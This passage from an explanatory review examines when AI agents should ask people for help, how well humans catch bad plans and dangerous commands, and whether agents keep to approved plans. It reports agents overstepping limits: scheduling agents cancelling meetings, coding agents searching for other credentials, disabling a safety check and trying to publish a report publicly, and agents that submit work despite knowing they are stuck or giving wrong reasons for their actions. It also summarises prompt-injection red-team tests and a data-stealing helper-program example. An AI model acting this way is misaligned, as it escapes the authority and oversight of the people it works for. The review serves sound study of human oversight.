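This led to mistakes. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its time limit had run out. Another cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. A third volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A fourth delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

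When a fixed time limit runs out, the decision returns to a system that asked for help because it was bad at making that decision. In the model that Scerri and colleagues later built, the five-minute limit works well when Friday's decision is about as good as the user's, and badly when the user's is ten times better. Waiting indefinitely for the user is also a poor solution, because the delay burdens her colleagues.

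### Planning the whole exchange

The later version planned a sequence of steps before it asked anything. For example, Friday could ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if she didn't answer, ask again, and only then decide on its own. The delay inconvenienced everyone a little but gave her more time to reply.

Friday found these sequences with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each situation that may follow an action and a value for each result. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states, which covered details such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. Solving it gave the best action in every state, so Friday could choose a different action when its user left her office. The model also allowed at most three delays per meeting.

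A simpler model shows how much the best sequence depends on circumstances:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous loss comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only the ranking matters. Asking the user nearly triples the value of the decision in the first situation but adds nothing in the second, where the user is unlikely to reply before the penalty becomes too large.

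Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and their assistants usually made at least half of the delays without being told to. The earlier disasters never recurred. Friday's typical mistake was asking a few minutes sooner than necessary.

Seven months of daily use is better evidence than most systems of this kind have. However, the users included the system's developers, and nobody ran the old version alongside the new one. People also adapted to the software, and some began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

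Not every decision needed such planning. Friday also chose speakers for research meetings by collecting bids from the other assistants and deciding when to close the bidding. Conditions varied little from one meeting to the next, so the developers tried replacing the decision process with three lines of code. The code asked the team leader, then decided alone at a time that depended on how many bids had come in. On records of three past auctions, it closed the bidding within a few hours of the original process.

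### How long to wait for a reply

The best waiting time for "ask, then decide" follows from a short calculation. Suppose replies arrive at a constant rate r, so that the average reply takes 1/r minutes. The person's decision is worth H, the system's is worth S, and waiting t minutes costs W(t). If the system waits until time T and then decides alone, the expected value is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r e^(−rt) (H − W(t)) dt + e^(−rT) (S − W(T)).

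The integral covers replies that arrive before T. The last term covers silence until T, which has probability e^(−rT). Differentiating gives

V′(T) = e^(−rT) [r(H − S) − W′(T)].

The exponential is always positive, so waiting longer is worthwhile as long as r(H − S) is greater than W′(T). The left side is the chance of a reply in the next moment multiplied by the improvement the reply would bring, and the right side is the loss from waiting through that moment.

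Suppose the relief truck, on its way to C, reaches a bridge that may be too weak. The planner in the cab can judge the bridge from camera images, while the dispatcher can phone someone who crossed it this morning. Let r = 0.1 per minute, H = 10, S = 6 and W(t) = 0.05t². Then r(H − S) = 0.4 and W′(t) = 0.1t, which are equal at t = 4, so the planner should decide alone after 4 minutes.

| Waiting time | Expected value |
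|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| 4 minutes | 6.7 |
| 10 minutes | 5.9 |
| Until she replies | 0.0 |

The dispatcher takes 10 minutes to reply on average, and replies within 4 minutes only about a third of the time. Waiting 10 minutes is slightly worse than not asking at all. Even the best waiting time adds only 0.7, so the planner shouldn't ask if interrupting the dispatcher does more harm than that.

The system should also wait less time for a person who is likely to reply slowly. Friday's users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. With those averages, the truck should wait 8 minutes for a dispatcher at her desk but only 40 seconds for one in the field.

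The result also depends on whether the loss per minute of waiting grows. If it stays at 0.3, r(H − S) is always greater and the truck should wait until she answers. If it stays at 0.5, the truck shouldn't wait at all. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for steady reply rates: a system that was right to hand over control has no reason to take it back unless that loss grows. In practice, a long silence often means that nobody is there, so the system should then lower its estimate of r and give up sooner.

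### When silence must mean stop

The 6 points for the planner's own decision are an average, which can hide a small chance of disaster. For example, if the planner decides to cross, there might be a 96% chance that the bridge holds, worth 10 points, and a 4% chance that it collapses, worth −90. The average is still 6, so if nobody answered the phone, the planner would send the truck across despite the risk of collapse.

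A larger penalty for a collapse would change the answer, but someone has to choose that penalty, and a dispatcher may have no right to put a number on her driver's life. The system should not act without a reply when a mistake could cause grave, irreversible harm. It should also wait when an action needs the person's consent for its own sake, such as spending their money or deleting data outside the authorised scope (the actions, data and systems they have allowed the agent to use). In those cases, even a perfect prediction of the person's answer doesn't replace their permission.

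A planner that stops by default can still limit how long it waits, by using the same formula with the value of a safe fallback in place of S. If turning back is worth 2, r(H − S) becomes 0.8, so the truck waits 8 minutes at the bridge and then drives home. The fallback has to be safe in the current situation. For example, a truck that is already halfway across should get off the bridge before it stops.

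Electric Elves let users forbid an action in certain circumstances. Some users barred the system from deciding without their reply in situations where they knew they would answer. Others forbade moving meetings to lunchtime. Friday treated these bans as constraints, however much value it expected from breaking them. It also avoided steps that might later leave it with only forbidden actions.

### A set of plausible actions

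Estimating p is harder when the planner is a language model, because the model can assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, an early method for deciding when such a planner needs help. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

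KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score, and KnowNo keeps those above a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, KnowNo shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot if none is right.

KnowNo sets the cut-off using practice scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. Suppose there are 99 scenarios and the user accepts a 15% failure rate. KnowNo ranks the scenarios by the model's confidence in the correct option and uses the 85th highest confidence as the cut-off. A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions in this ranking, so its correct option has at least an 85% chance of reaching the cut-off.

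With a cut-off of 0.3, if the model at the bridge gives "cross" 0.55 and "take the detour" 0.35, both options remain and the truck asks. If "cross" gets 0.75 and nothing else reaches 0.3, the truck crosses. A model with poor confidence scores needs a lower cut-off, which leaves more options and produces more questions, but the 85% guarantee still holds.

Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenarios and adjusted the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the practice sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they ranked whole sequences by the model's lowest confidence at any step. Ranking whole sequences matters because a robot that is right 85% of the time at each step completes only about 61% of three-step tasks, if the errors are independent.

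In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo's plans were right in 76% of trials and needed help at 58% of steps. A simpler method, which added options until their combined confidence reached a set total, had the same success rate but needed help at 72% of steps. Without any help, only 41% of the plans were right. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced human help by 10–24% compared with other methods. That reduction is useful, but the sorting robot still asked at least one question in 92% of its trials.

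The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out its plan. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

At the depot, a cut-off set in the dry season would guarantee nothing after a flood. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains a model to predict when a robot needs help, notes that the guarantees of the conformal methods it uses for comparison formally hold only when practice and test data come from the same distribution. Even then, the 85% is an average over all scenarios, so the truck could be right on every ordinary road and wrong at most of the dangerous bridges. Unlike Horvitz's rule, KnowNo also treats every failure equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave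 counts the same as moving the wrong block.

Later work has tried to make the system ask fewer questions by changing the language model. *CoFineLLM* (2025) takes the later conformal step into account when training the model, so that fewer options pass the cut-off. It reports substantially fewer requests for help.

### What an answer is worth

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Horvitz's rule based on how much an answer would improve the final decision. A language model lists the things a user might want and estimates their probabilities. For each possible question, the model generates possible answers and estimates how each would change those probabilities. The value of the question is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value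 outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the planner assigns a 70% probability to the dispatcher preferring village C to village B. The preferred village scores 10 and the other scores 4. Choosing C now has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A clear answer from the dispatcher would raise this to 10, so asking is worth 1.8 points. If every possible answer would lead to the same plan, asking is worth nothing, however uncertain the planner is about the answer, but a planner that asks whenever its confidence is low would still ask.

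Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games about animals, where a right answer scored 1, and on medical diagnosis, where it scored 10. The comparison methods included a fixed number of questions and various confidence thresholds, each tuned to the cost of a question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, produced these results:

| Cost of a question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
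|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Without any tuning, the method did best when the penalty for asking a question was low or moderate. At the highest penalty, it still asked questions and so did worse than the best alternative, which was never to ask. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking in time, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. The researchers chose the penalty themselves, but the burden a question puts on a real dispatcher changes from hour to hour.

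### Agents that don't notice what they are missing

All of these rules assume that the system can detect when it might be wrong. Coding agents such as Claude Code have a tool for asking the user questions, but *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that they seldom use it at the right time. The benchmark has 300 tasks that involve repairing software or querying a database in SQL. In each task, three to five pieces of necessary information are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick".

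The agent can question a simulated person, a language model that supplies missing information only if a question targets it. The benchmark measures the share of gaps that the agent uncovers and the share of its questions that are relevant. Both measures matter because an agent that uncovers four of five gaps with 50 questions has found 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions were relevant.

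| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps uncovered | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
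| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent that fills three of four gaps still fails, so the fall in solved tasks exaggerates how poorly the agents asked questions. The fourth column, which shows the share of gaps each model uncovered, is a fairer measure, and no model uncovered even two thirds. The designers rejected tasks that agents could solve by guessing, so the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary requests would go wrong.

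The GPT models rarely recognised that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Better confidence estimates would help with the GPT models' failures, but in those Claude failures the agent had already identified the problem and needed to act on it.

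*Ambig-SWE* (2025) also found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones in software tasks. When instructions were incomplete, interacting with the user improved performance by up to 74% over working without interaction. This suggests that asking helps, and that the difficulty is getting agents to do it.

Training seems to help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model earned more points for the share of gaps it had uncovered. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of common gaps. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there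 were only 30 test tasks in each field.

### Early questions and late ones

An agent that asks all its questions at the start could avoid only some of these failures, because many gaps aren't visible yet. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

Delaying a question can also make the answer less useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking for any kind of clarification led to worse results than never asking, presumably because the agent had to undo work it had built on a wrong assumption.

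Together, these results favour an agent that gathers information before it changes anything. A coding agent can read the files and run the existing tests, then ask about the goal before its first edit. The dispatcher's planner can check the roads and the stocks, then ask which villages matter most before the truck leaves.

Some agents use a much simpler trigger. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) counts a subtask as failed if it takes too many steps, and asks an expert after more than three failures in a row. This rule catches an agent that keeps acting without making progress, but misses one that quickly and confidently plans a delivery to the wrong village, which was the more common problem with the GPT models.

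The right moment to ask also depends on whether other agents need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses several agents that share one person's limited attention. Each can search for missing information, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or queue a question for the person. Once an agent has finished that work, the best policy is to choose between searching again and asking by comparing the number of failed searches with two thresholds.

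When an agent has more work it can do while waiting for an answer, it may be worth asking sooner. If the dispatcher has ten trucks, the planners with the most such work may therefore fill her queue first, and the truck at the bridge has to wait behind questions that could have come later. The person or the system also needs a rule for choosing which question to answer next, and order of arrival is a poor one.

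## Do people notice bad plans and dangerous steps?

A well-timed question helps only if the person answers it well, and plan approval helps only if she rejects bad plans. Designers often rely on her to do so because they can't foresee every situation a planner will meet. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping a person in the loop as the typical "safety valve" for this problem. They had already tested this safeguard with airline pilots.

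### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Pilots often have to change their route in the air, for example to avoid a storm. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three versions of a program that helps with this task. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, worked on the same four planning problems, and ten pilots used each version.

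| Version | What the pilot could do | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Draw routes, one navigation point at a time | Calculated fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes |
| Constraints | Also set limits on turbulence and precipitation | Also found the shortest route within those limits |
| Automatic | All of the above | Also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem |

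The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it didn't account for storms growing or moving differently. It automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A route further west was better, and the researchers had chosen this case because the program's suggestion was poor.

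One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three with the constraints version and four with the automatic one. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. If the version had no effect, Fisher's exact test gives about a 30% probability of a gap at least as wide as four against one. Layton and colleagues don't report a test for this comparison.

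The first problem gives stronger evidence that suggestions influence pilots. A storm blocked the way, and the program proposed a route close to the storm's northern edge. Nine of ten pilots chose this route with the constraints version and nine of ten with the automatic version, but only two of ten did when they had to sketch. Six of the pilots who sketched stayed further from the storm. All of these routes were reasonable, so the result shows that pilots followed the program's suggestion but not that it harmed them.

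### More than blind trust

The pilots who received the automatic suggestion did a lot of checking. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots with the constraints version. This makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, a less likely explanation for the third problem than it first seems.

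The pilots checked the routes unevenly. Several produced the western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the program's suggestion, the eastern route, because they had no other route left, without considering what would happen if the forecast for the eastern storms was wrong. One pilot who chose the eastern route this way said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

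Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to guide designers. They trace the difference on the first problem to what the pilots had to look at. Pilots who were sketching had to choose the next leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the map, saw how close the direct leg came to the storm, and wondered whether the storm might move. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. All thirty pilots could have zoomed in, but only those who were sketching needed to do so to finish their task.

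Making people do more of the planning can also lead to worse plans. On the second problem, a southern detour took about 8 minutes longer than a northern one because of headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one pilot with the constraints version and none with the automatic one. Three sketchers never looked at the winds. On the third problem, one sketcher flew around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another drew the dangerous eastern route himself, because he chose each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one.

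Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should calculate the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, and let the pilot compare them. At the depot, the planner would show "A, then B" next to "A, then C" instead of only the plan with the higher score. A dispatcher who has to choose between B and C has a reason to think about the roads. But she may consider only those two plans, even if the right decision is to keep the truck in the yard. The researchers raise the same concern about their proposal.

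### Better routine work, worse recovery

Many later experiments varied how much a machine did and measured what happened when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 of them, from fields such as aviation and process control. It ranked the systems in each experiment by their degree of automation and compared this ranking with how well people performed.

More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over. The average rank correlations were 0.51 and −0.34, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The losses were greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. At the depot, that boundary lies between a screen that lists the fuel for each trip and one that names two villages. For experiments that crossed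 this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though apparently based on only two experiments.

A breakdown is easier to notice than a bad plan. If the depot's computer stops working, the dispatcher knows she has to plan the trips herself, but if it recommends a flooded road, everything looks normal. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign that people had lost track of the situation. Such mistakes also became more common with more automation, but the correlation was weaker (−0.29) and the experiments' results were inconsistent.

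Jamieson and Skraaning think the criteria for choosing the 18 experiments were reasonable. But they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system, because its behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size at any particular depot.

### Trust in plausible plans

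Bad plans are in one respect harder to notice when a language model writes them, because even a faulty plan usually reads well. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could only watch, a second could edit the plan, a third could correct or replace each action during execution, and a fourth could do both. Three of the six plans contained a flaw. The table shows how often each group ended with the right result.

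| Task | Initial plan | Watched only | Edited plan | Checked actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
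| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, and the results for individual tasks are more informative. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades under one main step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. Although the tutorial had explained this rule, only about 12% of the participants who could edit the plan ended with both trades done.

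Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But they often changed the wrong things, and editing lowered the quality of all three plans that were originally correct. In the alarm task, editing reduced the share of correct results from 95% to 75% among people who had no say in execution.

Checking actions helped most in the Japan task. The plan was correct, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Most people who could correct the agent's actions still didn't get the right result, but 23% did, compared with 6% of those who only watched. Nobody could have found this fault during plan approval, because it arose only when the agent carried out the plan. Across the experiment, about a third of the plans with the top quality rating still led to a wrong result.

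Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. According to the published averages, the 127 people who saw the plans but couldn't edit them distrusted both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones about 13% of the time, so their trust gave almost no indication of which plans were sound.

That comparison is rough, because the flawed and correct plans belonged to different tasks. Some of the "flawed" plans also usually worked. The credit card payment plan lacked a step, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of the runs that people only watched, so trusting it was fairly sensible. The currency plan is a clearer test because it was certain to fail as written. Of the two groups that couldn't edit it, 11% of one and 20% of the other distrusted it.

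He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant admitted leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine". Involvement increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence, but it didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had gone well.

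Newer models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rule of one action per step is a peculiarity of this system. The participants were also crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Someone moving their own 10,000 euros would presumably read more carefully. Still, the currency plan shows that approving a plan can require knowing how the agent works. Every line was sensible, and only someone who remembered how the agent turned steps into actions could see the fault.

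### One dangerous command among routine ones

When a coding agent asks for approval of every action, its user may have to decide on dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with so many requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had them work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

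Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
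|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column is the most relevant to using a person as a second check behind the classifier. People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

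People did better on the commands that the classifier blocked, stopping 137 of 937 (about 15%). At that rate, they would have caught 17 of the 116 instead of 6. Apparently, commands that look harmless to the classifier also tend to look harmless to people. Two reviewers who miss the same commands add less protection than you would expect from their separate scores. The 5% is based on only six catches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

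The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. AMBIPOM's users likewise checked less over time. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. Showing people fewer requests might prevent the decline but still leave them missing most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly chose when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster.

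### How far the experiment carries

Anthropic sells the product that the experiment favours, and it published the results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication. The design also has weaknesses that don't depend on who ran the experiment.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. Some may have approved the command because they correctly assumed that it could do no real damage in a test environment. They would probably be more careful with their own company's database. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than a developer with a deadline. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what people catch at work, and probably too low for work they care about. But they would have to do more than six times as well to match the classifier, and higher stakes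 alone seem unlikely to close that gap.

The experiment also measured only one kind of error, failing to stop dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused every command would never make that error, but she would block all the harmless commands too. A fair comparison between people and the classifier would need to include how many harmless commands each would have stopped, which Anthropic doesn't report for the experiment.

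In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his weblog with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agrees that the fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

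### What happens in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions with automatic review, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where scores of 7 or above cover damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review.

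These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with automatic review. There would then be 63 serious cases with manual approval and 72 with automatic review, so automatic review would have done slightly worse. If the system had flagged 1,000 of each, there would be 63 and 24. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

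The users also chose their own mode. Some may keep manual approval for delicate work on live systems and use automatic review for safer tasks, which would produce a difference even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The sample included only accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data, and a language model graded the harm. The comparison found a difference in the same direction as the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that the type of review was the cause.

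Two outside firms tested the automatic review against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review switched on.

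The second result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without any review of their actions. The effect of automatic review was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Neither firm's test included human reviewers, so neither test supports Anthropic's claim that automatic review did at least as well as people on every measure.

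Willison doubts that a classifier can stop every attack of this kind. In his example, the instructions for an outside software package tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The request looks ordinary, but the helper program steals the user's data. A person who sees only the command to run the program would have no better chance of noticing than the classifier, because the command doesn't show what the program does.

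Many users no longer review every request. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. A company that relies on manual approval may therefore have much less of it than its policy suggests.

### Plans get more scrutiny than permission requests

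Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for single actions as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve most requests if most were safe, and Anthropic thinks that most are probably for safe, routine commands. The experiment makes careless clicking a convincing explanation because it shows what people do when a request is dangerous.

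Judging by the 39%, people seem to read plans more closely than permission requests. Plans arrive less often, describe the work in terms users understand, and come when changing direction still takes little effort. They also give users more to disagree with. Users may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach or have just remembered a requirement. People who ask to see a plan before the work begins may also be the most inclined to revise it.

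A rejection rate doesn't show whether users reject the right plans. Suppose 10 out of 100 plans contain a serious fault and users reject 39. They might have caught all 10 and rejected 29 others because of taste. But if their rejections had nothing to do with the faults, they would have caught only about 4 of the 10 by chance and approved the other 6.

The currency task is a reason not to assume that users will notice bad plans. Most of the people who could edit plans in that experiment changed at least one, but few fixed the plan that was bound to fail. They were not professional developers working on their own code, so Claude Code's users may well do better. Anthropic could test this by planting faults in plans, as its vendor planted dangerous commands, and also counting how many sound plans users reject.

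Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That is reasonable advice for an engineer who knows the system and has one important change to review, but none of the experiments tested a reviewer in that position. The closest were the airline pilots, who had the expertise and only four problems to solve, and even their performance depended on what the program led them to look at.

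## What keeps a system to the plan that was approved?

A person who carefully reads and approves a plan controls what it says, but whether she also controls the work depends on how the system carries out the plan.

Suppose the dispatcher approves "A, then C". A conventional plan executor, the program that carries out a search planner's plan, takes the actions in order. Before each one, it checks the preconditions against the latest readings, and if one fails, it stops and reports. If the truck returns from A with 5 units of fuel instead of 6, the truck stays in the yard. Unless its designers also let it re-plan, the executor may stop before the end of the approved plan, but it won't skip, reorder or add actions.

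Some executors simulate the whole remaining plan instead of checking one action at a time. Suppose she has approved "C, then A", and before the truck leaves, news reaches the depot that, because of the flood, the trip to C will now take 7 units. The trip is still possible, so an executor that checks only the next action sends the truck to C. It comes back with 3 units, too few for A. An executor that simulates the whole plan detects the problem before the truck leaves, when it can still serve both A and B.

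A language-model agent holds the plan as text. At each step, the model writes the next action based on its instructions, the plan and the results so far. The plan makes some actions more likely but rules none out. If the truck comes back from A with 5 units, the agent may well send it to B, which is feasible and perhaps sensible, but isn't what the dispatcher approved.

A system's freedom to choose its own commands is hard to remove, because plans for software work rarely list them all. A plan such as "Fix the failing login test" doesn't name the files to change. For the same reason, a program can't simply compare each command with the approved plan. It would have to determine, for example, whether deleting a certain folder is part of fixing the test.

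In several cases that Anthropic has published, an agent departed from the approved plan after an ordinary step failed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that met a login error and started searching for other credentials, and another that retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. Anthropic also reports that when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A conventional executor would have stopped at each failure, but the agents tried to work around it.

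### How developers use an approved plan

Many developers nevertheless use the plan as if it were a record of the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents professionally, 12 of them daily. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance.** Developers write standing instructions, configure how much the agent may do alone, and list things it must never delete.
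- **Co-planning.** They draft a plan with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes write the crucial piece of code themselves.
- **Monitoring in real time.** They read the agent's log or reasoning as it works, and pause or stop it.
- **Review afterwards.** They read the changed code, run tests and ask for repairs.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because participants handed over small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. One participant also found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

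Most of the effort therefore came before and after execution. Before execution, developers struggled to decide how much to specify. One described asking for a program that goes from X to Y with a break at T, and getting exactly that break when they wanted its length to be a parameter. Another noticed they were over-explaining, for instance by telling the agent to use Python when that seemed obvious. Developers couldn't know in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved.

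Once the agent had finished, several participants judged its work by the plan. One looked at the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Reading a plan is much easier than reading code, especially someone else's code. But judging the work this way is reliable only if the agent followed the plan, which participants had reasons to doubt. One said agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes go off on a tangent. Another estimated that about 10% of the time, the agent confidently gave a wrong reason for what it had done.

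Participants also relied on passing tests, which are better evidence because they check the program itself. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so an agent can pass them all and still have changed a part of the program that the plan never mentioned. Some participants were more thorough, including one who read and approved every line of serious work. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which seems reasonable when nobody depends on the result.

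The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and recruitment started with professional contacts. Most had generous budgets and long experience, and their tasks were small. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four categories partly reflect the questions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the current generation of agents. The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but they don't show how common the shortcuts are or how often the agents' work departed from the plans.

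### Limits that don't rely on the plan

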